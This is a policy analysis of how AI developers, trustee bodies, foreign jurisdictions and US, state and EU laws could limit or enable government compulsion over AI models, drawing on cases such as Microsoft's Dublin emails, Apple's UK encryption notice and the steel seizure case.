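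The two bodies also differ in their ability to fund litigation. The Class T share pays nothing, so Anthropic's trustees would have to get the company's board to fund a lawsuit. The OpenAI Foundation is wealthy enough to hire its own lawyers and run its own campaign, though its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares.

Trustees could also resign and explain why, or stay and publish a dissent. Either step is easy and needs no majority. Public statements from four well-known people, one of them a former head of the central bank, would get far more attention than a changed sentence in a transparency report. Whether they are free to speak depends on confidentiality terms that the public has not seen.

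### Pressing the trustees themselves

A government can pressure trustees who stand in its way, much as Schelling's seller could pressure the holder of the buyer's bet. It has no power to dismiss Anthropic's trustees, who are private citizens, but they all have other jobs and reputations that it could threaten.

The Trump administration has pressured people in comparable positions. In 2025 the president signed orders against several law firms whose clients or lawyers he disliked, restricting their security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals instead, promising a total of nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the president supported, even though they too were wealthy and had excellent lawyers and good legal arguments.

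In 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard, Stubbs's employer, and a judge later ruled the freeze unlawful. Shah's organisation works in global health, where the US government has long been among the largest funders. Fontaine's think tank depends on good relations with the people who run defence policy. Nobody has reported any pressure on these trustees, but the government could threaten an institution each of them cares about, even though none of them owns Anthropic stock.

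The OpenAI Foundation is also vulnerable because, as a charity, it depends on the IRS for its tax exemption. Federal law makes it a crime for the president to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer, but in 2025 Trump publicly declared that Harvard would lose its exemption. Even the prospect of a long dispute could worry a charity whose wealth is in one company's shares.

Officials could stop the trustees from replacing a director by pressuring only a few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a director takes a majority of the trustees in office, and that each trustee has an independent 30% chance of giving way. With five trustees, three must give way to block a replacement, which has about a 16% chance. With one seat vacant, two are enough, because the other two fall short of the required majority of three, and the chance rises to about 35%. A single decision-maker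 would give way 30% of the time, so on these assumptions a four-member Trust is slightly worse at resisting pressure than one person.

### What happened to officials with legal protection

Members of independent US agencies have stronger formal protection than private trustees, because Congress wrote it into law. The president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these grounds. Lower courts ordered her return, but in September the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered her case, as it had already done with members of two labour agencies.

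The Federal Reserve fared better. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Fed governor Lisa Cook over claims that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before taking office. She denied wrongdoing. Lower courts kept her in her post, and the Supreme Court left her there until it could hear arguments in January 2026. The Court had already signalled that it saw the Fed as different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

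For an AI company, what happened while these cases were pending matters more than who wins. Slaughter was out of office for nearly all of that time, so her legal protection did not affect her agency's decisions, while Cook kept voting on interest rates. If a court restores a trustee a year later, that will not stop an agency that has already copied the model weights. A trustee body should therefore arrange for its members to keep their powers during any dispute about their removal.

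Cook's case also shows how an accusation about a protected official's private life can make her vulnerable. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the central bank with grand jury subpoenas over his testimony about a building renovation. He said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. The next day, former Fed chairs including Bernanke, who joined Anthropic's Trust that summer, condemned the inquiry in a joint statement. At least one trustee therefore has a record of objecting in public to this kind of pressure. It helped Powell that investors all over the world watch the Fed. An AI company's trustees would have a smaller audience.

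Private trustees are harder for the government to dismiss than members of independent agencies. The president claims the power to dismiss agency members because they exercise executive authority on his behalf, an argument that doesn't apply to the trustees of a private company. To remove them, the government would need the company's help, a new law or a court. But protection from dismissal matters only if the office has the power to stop something. The Fed sets interest rates itself, while Anthropic's trustees can only choose the people who make the company's decisions.

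### Trustees with a veto over the weights

A stronger design would give trustees direct control over the model officials want. A developer could encrypt the weights of a withheld model and split the key among five trustees, so that decryption requires at least three parts. Three of the trustees would live outside the United States. The company's executives could then truthfully tell officials that they could not hand over the model.

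The scheme suits only a model that nobody is using. A company's computers need the weights in usable form to run a model, so a developer that serves a model to customers or uses it for its own research already has what the trustees are supposed to be guarding. The developer would also have to destroy every earlier copy, including the versions engineers save during training.

The agency would still order the company to produce the weights, and the company would then ask the trustees for their parts of the key. Courts could order the two US trustees to hand over their parts and jail them if they refused, but that would yield only two parts. The agency would also need a part from one of the trustees abroad, so a judge would closely examine whether the company could get it with a serious effort.

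Courts have considered this arrangement in cases about hidden money. Denyse and Michael Anderson, whom the FTC had sued over a telemarketing scheme, kept their profits in a Cook Islands trust with a clause that removed them as trustees if a court tried to compel them to act. When a US judge ordered them to return the money to the United States, the foreign trustee invoked the clause and refused, and the judge jailed the couple for contempt. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1999. It doubted that the Andersons had really given up control, and was wary of excusing an inability to comply that they had arranged in order to resist such orders.

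An AI developer would have a better case than the Andersons. It would not be hiding the proceeds of a fraud, and if it had truly lost control, a court could not use contempt to force it to do the impossible. But the company would have to prove that it had lost control, and features that make the arrangement safer for the company would weaken its case. If the founders could replace the foreign trustees, or if shareholders could amend the trust, a judge could order the company to use those powers. The judge would probably look first at the provisions that Anthropic included in case its experiment went wrong.

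Even if the company removed all such powers and the foreign trustees held firm, the agency could still order the company to retrain the model, as it could after a deletion. Retraining would take months, which would defeat an agency that wanted the model for a passing crisis but not one that wanted it for a long rivalry with another country. Officials who knew of the scheme could also act before the key was split, while the engineers still had the finished weights.

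Trustees could permanently lock the company out of its own model if they lost their parts of the key, fell out with one another or came under pressure from their own governments. A foreign government might even be able to pressure the trustees more easily than US officials could.

### Whether trustees should be able to refuse

Critics object that unelected trustees should not block an elected government. Anthropic's trustees choose one another, and nobody outside the company can vote them out. Its founding documents give these four people a very broad mandate to look after the interests of humanity. If they kept a model from the military during a war and turned out to be wrong, the people harmed could not hold them to account. The same objection applies to executives, but less strongly, because customers and investors can punish a chief executive.

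The objection that it is undemocratic for trustees to back a refusal has little force against the Trust as it stands. A valid order takes effect whatever the trustees think. Without one, officials are asking for voluntary help, which any private person may decline. Trustees who back a refusal are no more undemocratic than a supplier who turns down a contract. An elected government that wants more can ask Congress for a law, which is a far more democratic process than an informal request from an official.

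The objection is much stronger against the foreign trustees with their split key, since they could block a lawful order that a court had reviewed and upheld. A defender would have to argue that some models are too dangerous for any government to have, even an elected one. Some people believe that, and it is a serious position for a model that could help design a pandemic. But the trustees would have to judge whether a demand was reckless or justified, perhaps within hours and without access to the classified evidence. A demand might be justified, for example, if the agency needed the model to find a defence against an attack already under way.

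A narrower mandate would help, in which trustees could veto only a short published list of acts, such as handing over the weights of a model above a stated biological-weapons threshold. They could also commit to lifting a veto once a court had heard both sides. This would make a rushed or unlawful demand harder to enforce and leave a lawful one to the courts. The company would also have to publish the trust agreement in full, because trustees who claim the right to refuse a government on the public's behalf should let the public read their instructions.

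## Operating in several countries, from Microsoft in Ireland to Apple in Britain

Foreign trustees are useful to a developer because an American judge cannot easily jail them. For the same reason, a developer could put staff, model weights or a legal entity in another country. If the only usable copy of a withheld model were in London, US officials would need British help to get it. The British government might also defend a company that had become important to its economy. Technology companies have tested both ideas for more than a decade, mostly in disputes over customers' data.

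### What can move and who keeps control of it

Moving something abroad often leaves control of it at headquarters, and courts care more about control than about location.

| What moves abroad | Who normally controls it afterwards | What the home government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | The parent company's engineers, by remote access | Order the parent to fetch it |
| Model weights | Anyone who can copy or run them, including engineers at headquarters | Order headquarters to copy them back, or require a licence before they leave |
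| Staff | The staff themselves | Summon its own citizens, and restrict what headquarters may share with foreign colleagues |
| Ownership | Shareholders and the directors they elect | Order a parent at home to use its power over a foreign subsidiary |
| Computing hardware | Whoever runs the data centre, within reach of the host country's police | Restrict the sale of further chips |

A developer in California can easily copy its model's weights to London, but this does not stop the US government from obtaining the model unless the developer deletes every copy at home. A foreign copy is more useful against an order to stop offering the model, provided the foreign office can run it without help from headquarters.

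People are harder to command. A US court can summon an American living abroad to testify or produce documents, and according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, a consular official usually delivers the subpoena. But no court can easily make an engineer in London retrain a model. Google DeepMind comes closest to this arrangement among leading developers because its headquarters are in London. However, US officials can send their order to its US owner, Alphabet.

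### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whose account investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin, in a data centre run by a Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft's system had stored them there because of the country the customer entered when signing up, which nobody checked. Staff at some of Microsoft's US offices could retrieve the emails remotely.

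Microsoft and the government disagreed about whether this warrant worked like a search or a subpoena. Officers generally can't use a search warrant outside US territory. A subpoena orders its recipient to produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever that is. The magistrate judge thought the warrant worked like a subpoena, because Microsoft's own staff would collect the emails. Microsoft refused to retrieve them and agreed to a finding of contempt so that it could appeal.

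Microsoft won in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). The judges held that Congress had written the 1986 law on stored emails to protect privacy within the United States and had given no indication in it that warrants should apply abroad. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. Ireland and a member of the European Parliament had both filed briefs in the case.

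The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but never ruled on it. On 23 March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) as part of a large spending law. The act added a section to the US Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to hand over customer data within its control whether it is "within or outside of the United States". Investigators obtained a new warrant, and the US Department of Justice (2018) told the justices that Microsoft's only objection no longer applied. In April the US Supreme Court found that no live dispute remained.

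Storing the emails in Dublin delayed investigators for more than four years, compared with six weeks for Apple's encryption in the San Bernardino case. But the delay depended on an old statute that didn't address foreign servers, and Congress fixed that with one sentence. A gap in the law protects a developer only until legislators notice it, and a court victory is likely to draw their attention.

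The CLOUD Act would not itself oblige a developer to produce model weights, because it covers customers' communications and records. Officials would need another power, such as the Defense Production Act. But the idea behind the CLOUD Act is older and broader. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) recounts that the United States entered into its first treaty on sharing evidence, with Switzerland, in 1977 because criminals were hiding money behind Swiss banking secrecy. Prosecutors also found a quicker method: they served subpoenas on the US branches of foreign banks and obtained records from abroad, even where handing them over broke the other country's secrecy law. The method is named after the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank that a US court fined about $1.8 million in the 1980s for delay in producing records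 from its Caribbean branches.

A developer that moved its headquarters to London but kept an office in San Francisco would be in the Canadian bank's position. To get out of reach of US authorities, it would have to give up its US staff, assets and customers, or hand the weights to a foreign company it did not control.

### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Apple's dispute with Britain involves a demand from a country where the company merely does business. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read those backups even with a warrant.

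In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that makes a company keep or build the means to carry out surveillance warrants. The *Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February. According to *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) by FIPR, a British technology policy group, it applied to Apple's users worldwide, and the company could not tell even the US Congress about it. A later court document, reported by Computer Weekly, suggested that the notice covered all data in iCloud, not just the encrypted backups.

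Later that February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a back door to any product and never would, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple had kept that promise, but British customers lost the protection. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that, as far as outsiders can tell, withdrawing the feature amounted to compliance.

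Apple also sued at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national security cases. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025, partly because American politicians had already discussed the notice in public. President Trump had compared the notice to something you hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had ordered a legal review.

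US pressure won a concession for Americans but not for British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes an unnamed British official who told the *Financial Times* in July 2025 that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". In August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that would have given access to Americans' data. In September the Home Office issued a new order limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

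Britain might settle for access to British users' backups alone, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that access to everyone's backups is worth 60 to the Home Office and that American anger does it 30 in harm, leaving a net gain of 30. Access to British users' backups is worth only 45, but if Washington barely objects, the harm falls to 5 and the net gain is 40, so the Home Office does better by giving up access to foreign users' backups. In the terms used earlier, its demand could be divided, and the US government raised the override cost of only one part.

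Apple's first claim ended in October 2025, when the tribunal dismissed it because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' view that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful and that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The government responded that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

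Apple could withdraw one feature from one foreign market and leave its design intact everywhere else. Similarly, an American AI developer could stop offering its model in Britain if the British government told it to weaken a classifier. It can't withdraw from the United States in the same way, because its engineers, investors and most of its computers are there.

### Access by a foreigner as an export

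US export rules complicate any plan to spread a developer across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), part of the Commerce Department's regulations, defines an export as sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export, and the June order relied on this provision. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa does.

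Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user, and most unlisted technology can go to most countries without one. So whether a developer can move weights to London without a licence depends on whether the department has put them on a control list or sent the company a specific order.

In January 2025 the Biden administration created a general rule controlling the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, an American developer could probably send weights to a friendly country today. The department could quickly close that route with a letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June 2026.

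That letter went beyond weights by treating a foreigner's ordinary use of Fable or Mythos as an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, like Mayer Brown, doubts that the rules allow this. The department's best reply is that use permits distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers and so copies part of its ability. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner object code (the machine-readable form of a program) as a deemed export, although a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay sees no reason to treat the slow extraction of a model's abilities differently.

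Access to the weights themselves, by contrast, probably does count as a release of technology, according to the essay. This matters most for a developer's own foreign staff, whom the June order also covered. A developer with a research team in London could therefore lose that team's help with its newest model overnight, even if nobody there had broken a promise.

The next order might also provoke less protest. In June Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut everyone off, and American customers complained too. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can now sort its users, a future order could leave Americans connected and cut off only people who cannot vote in US elections, which would carry much less political risk for officials.

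The regulations do not cover published software, so a developer could avoid many of these controls by publishing its model's weights. Publication would prevent any one government from withdrawing the model, but it would also make the model available to every government and criminal that wanted it. A developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model could not use this exemption without breaking its promise.

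### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology, so a Chinese developer might also need permission to move a model out of the government's reach.

Even without export controls, moving a model abroad might achieve little. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other ways Chinese officials can influence AI companies, including party channels, security reviews, model registration and control over access to computing power. These give officials less need to seize a company.

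### Invitations from London, Berlin and Vienna

After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, politicians in several countries invited the company to expand there. DW reported in March 2026 that Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, had written to the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission. He proposed offering Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, with money from European investors including pension funds. In April officials at Britain's technology ministry were working on proposals for a larger London office and a joint stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, citing the *Financial Times*.

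The June export order led to another invitation, this time from Austria. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", as quoted in Aaj TV's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Pröll conceded that people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

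These invitations have led to new offices but no change of control. AI News reported that Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser. In April it announced an expansion in London, which *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) described as a possible "political signal" to Washington. In October it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and testing, though *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company gave no headcount or budget. Anthropic is still a Delaware corporation, and it went public in November under a US registration.

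Anthropic has good reasons to stay in America. Pröll could offer legal certainty and market access, but he could not offer the computing power that Anthropic uses there or release the company from US export rules. Moving would involve exporting weights and know-how, and officials who had just cut off foreign users would be unlikely to let the whole company leave. *The Cairo Review* lists a "major offshore compute loophole" among the shocks that could push Washington towards firmer control of AI companies, so a visible attempt to leave might prompt the override it was meant to prevent.

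### A second government as defender and as claimant

A company has some reason to hope that another government will defend it, since the US government defended Apple. The US had leverage over Britain and its own citizens to protect, but it lost interest once the notice no longer covered Americans.

Britain had much less influence in the other direction. Over the weekend after the June order, Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House to restore British access to Anthropic's models. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) quotes a source close to Trump as saying there was "zero chance". The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The controls ended when Anthropic satisfied Washington, and nothing in the public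 record suggests that the foreign protests sped this up.

A foreign government also defends its own interests, which may differ from the developer's. Britain and Austria wanted access to a model that Washington had withdrawn, and neither was trying to help Anthropic keep a dangerous model away from officials. If the Pentagon demanded a version without safeguards, a friendly government might object, or it might ask for the same version.

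Every country where a developer operates can make its own demands. British technical capability notices apply to communications companies, and lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot service is one. If it is, the Home Office could secretly order a developer with a London office to keep the ability to read users' conversations, which could interfere with promises the developer made elsewhere. Shortly before the tribunal's September hearing, US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress. A developer under the same restriction could not keep a promise to publish every government order, even if no American law prevented publication.

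Developers can also limit a foreign government's access to their models. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would now review such models. Withholding a model has a drawback for a developer worried about state compulsion, because a foreign institute that has tested a model is one of the few bodies outside the United States that could say with authority that a later version had lost its safeguards.

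### Splitting weights or keys among countries

If keeping one copy abroad doesn't help, a developer could divide a model so that no single government can get all of it. In an invented example, each of three governments has an independent 5% chance each year of forcing whoever holds the model on its territory to give it up. If there is a full copy in each country, the chance that at least one government succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly triple the risk of keeping one copy at home.

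If the developer encrypts the weights, it could split the key into three parts, one in each country, so that any two parts unlock the model. At least two governments would then have to succeed in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.7%.

That figure depends on the governments acting separately, which allies may not do. If two of the three enforce each other's demands, a successful demand by either yields both parts, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. This is about twice the risk of leaving the model in one country. The United States and Britain already have an agreement that lets each seek data directly from companies in the other, so splitting a key between them would be a poor choice. It would be better to use countries that distrust each other, but few American companies could give part of the key to such a country without alarming Washington.

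Export rules also apply, but they exempt unclassified technology that stays encrypted from end to end and is not stored in Russia or certain other countries under arms embargoes. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of a model in Dublin without a licence. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, using "access information" such as a key to release technology needs the same permission as exporting the technology. The developer would have to set up the scheme before officials thought of controlling the model, in keeping with Schelling's rule that a commitment must come before the threat.

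Like the trustees' split key, this scheme protects a model only while nobody is using it. To protect a model in use, a developer could divide the model itself. A language model passes text through a series of layers, so the developer could keep the first half of the layers in Virginia and the second half in Ireland, and neither country would hold a working model.

Splitting a model across the Atlantic would make it slower. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token would have to cross the ocean and return before the model could start the next. A round trip takes roughly 75 thousandths of a second, so the model could write at most about 13 tokens a second in any one conversation. Transit would add 75 seconds to a 1,000-token answer, and more than four hours to the work of an agent that writes 200,000 tokens while working on software. Engineers could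 reduce the delay by having a small model guess several tokens ahead, and the company could serve many customers in parallel, but the product would still be much slower than a rival's. The delay would be worse in training, because the two halves would have to exchange far more data.

Staff also need the whole model. Engineers fixing faults and safety researchers studying its internals would have to wait for a colleague overseas or work on a complete copy. If a company makes a complete copy every time something breaks, officials can wait for the next fault and demand that copy. A divided model is harder to steal, though, because a thief would need to break into two sites. For a model in storage, preventing theft may be a better reason to split the key than resisting government compulsion.

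Under the control test, the parts abroad would have to belong to someone the developer could not command. Microsoft's Dublin subsidiary would not qualify, because Microsoft owned it. A foreign government would qualify. An American court could not easily order it to do anything, and the developer could truthfully say that it did not control the decision. But that government would then have a veto over an American company's model, and it could trade the veto for something it wanted more. Under American pressure, Britain gave up its demand for Americans' backups within about seven months of serving the notice, and Washington would presumably press just as hard for half a key.

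## Safety rules set by law in California, New York, the EU and Congress

A foreign government that holds part of a key can trade that part away. A legislature can go further by setting a safety floor, which makes certain demands illegal before any official makes them. Most AI safety laws now in force do only part of this. They bind developers, who may be fined for giving in to officials, but they put few duties on the officials who pressure them.

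### Three laws and whom they bind

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California's, since a 2026 amendment | Strictest duties for general-purpose models above a presumed 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
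| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Government use | Leaves out lawful federal activity and gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Puts its duties on developers, not federal agencies | Leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

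California's SB 53 turns part of a conditional safety commitment into a legal duty. A large developer must publish how it will manage catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage). The state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million, half a percent of what Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have been worth, so it would rarely decide whether a company gives in to government pressure. The developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and it may redact details to protect national security.

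The federal government can avoid even these duties by contract. Suppose a developer's framework requires classifiers for every customer, and the Pentagon offers a contract that requires them to be off. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so California could not fine the developer for switching them off. The developer could still refuse the contract, but it could no longer tell the Pentagon that state law prohibited the change, which is the most useful protection a law could have given it. The word "strictly" probably preserves the duty to publish the change, unless the contract forbids that too.

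New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the ban and closely follows California's law, but it also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Specialists there may notice when a published safeguard disappears.

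The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh most government contracts. The act also binds governments in their civilian work. For example, public authorities may not use AI for social scoring, and police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes. But the act leaves national security to the member states. If the French defence ministry asked a French developer for a version without safeguards for use only by the army, the act would not cover it. A US order that changed the version sold in Europe could still get the developer into trouble with the European Commission, but an order about the Pentagon's own copy would not.

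### Why a valid federal order outranks a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A developer that cannot obey both SB 53 and an order under the Defense Production Act must obey the order, and section 707 of that act would probably shield it from the SB 53 fine. This holds only if a federal statute or the Constitution authorises the order. If officials exceed their powers, the state duty still applies, and the state's attorney general can argue that in court. A developer under pressure would then have the support of an official who has a legal staff and answers to the state's voters.

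States also have little power over whom the federal government hires as contractors. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a contractor who had started work at an Air Force base without an Arkansas licence. Congress had already told federal agencies how to choose responsible contractors, and Arkansas could not add its own test. A state that tried to license the Pentagon's AI suppliers would probably lose in court for the same reason.

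An act of Congress has the same rank as the statute behind the order, and it can bind the defence secretary directly. If Congress forbids a use of AI, a president who wants to restore it must win a vote in both houses or persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Supporters of a ban also tried to add one to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Negotiators dropped it shortly before Congress passed the bill, and this year's version could include another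 attempt, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*.

Two 2026 drafts in Congress would combine federal rules with limits on state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

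Developers have a fair complaint that many state rules are hard to follow at once. But replacing those rules with a federal statute would also move enforcement from officials such as California's attorney general, who does not work for the president and has no military use for a model, to a federal regulator, who works for the same government that may be pressing the developer. For a company worried about government compulsion, giving up the state laws would be worthwhile only if the federal statute also limited federal officials.

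### The steel seizure case

The leading case on a president's power to seize property without Congress's approval arose during the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief because no statute fitted. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow.

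The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. When Congress wrote the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, it considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes, but rejected the idea and instead let them ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. Truman had not used that procedure.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test that courts still use. A president has the most power when acting with the authority of Congress and the least when acting against its will. When Congress has been silent, the president's power falls in between, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on circumstances.

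Many demands on AI developers now fall in that twilight zone. The president would be in the strongest position with an order that clearly fits the Defense Production Act. If officials simply seized a model's weights, the developer could point out that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. That argument is weaker than the steel companies' was, since Congress did not debate and reject the seizure of AI models. The president would be in the weakest position if Congress had expressly banned the action, and presidents rarely win such cases. One exception is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Court let the president ignore a law about how passports describe Jerusalem because it held that only the president can recognise foreign states.

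The steel companies got a final ruling in only 55 days, but the government held the mills for nearly all of that time and got the steel it wanted. The owners got their mills back undamaged, whereas nobody can return copied model weights. A legal safety floor for AI models would therefore need a court to rule before any weights are transferred.

### Limits on the Pentagon in the defence bill

In a March letter to OpenAI and other AI suppliers, six Democratic senators wrote that binding rules for military AI are ultimately the responsibility of Congress, and that companies may reasonably set their own limits until Congress acts (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They also asked whether any contract would prevent a company from telling Congress about unlawful use.

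The most advanced attempt to fill the gap is in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the bill would require military personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that human operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that it would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US.

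The weapons rule is weaker than the contract clause Anthropic defended. It mostly writes the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law, and the bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of such weapons. But the defence secretary could no longer change the parts written into law alone. The surveillance rule is closer to Anthropic's clause, although the Arms Control Association considers it less specific than the surveillance rules in rival Democratic bills.

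A statutory ban would also stop the Pentagon from lawfully turning to another supplier's model when Anthropic refuses a use. In the earlier invented example, Anthropic's refusal withheld only 10 of the 80 that unrestricted use of Claude was worth to the Pentagon. A ban would withhold all 80. It would also apply to contracts that allow "any lawful use", because a use that Congress has banned is no longer lawful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all get the same limit without negotiating for it.

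Most of the Senate text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, Coons's office (2026) linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insist on safeguards. Their version required human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). That threshold fits Anthropic's argument that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and it would let the rule loosen as models improve. The Senate bill gives much of the work of measuring reliability to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

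The House bill gives the Pentagon more discretion. Basumallik and colleagues write that it would have the department update its own policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility for the use of force. The department would also have to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A requirement to write a policy is a weak constraint because the officials it binds decide most of what the policy says.

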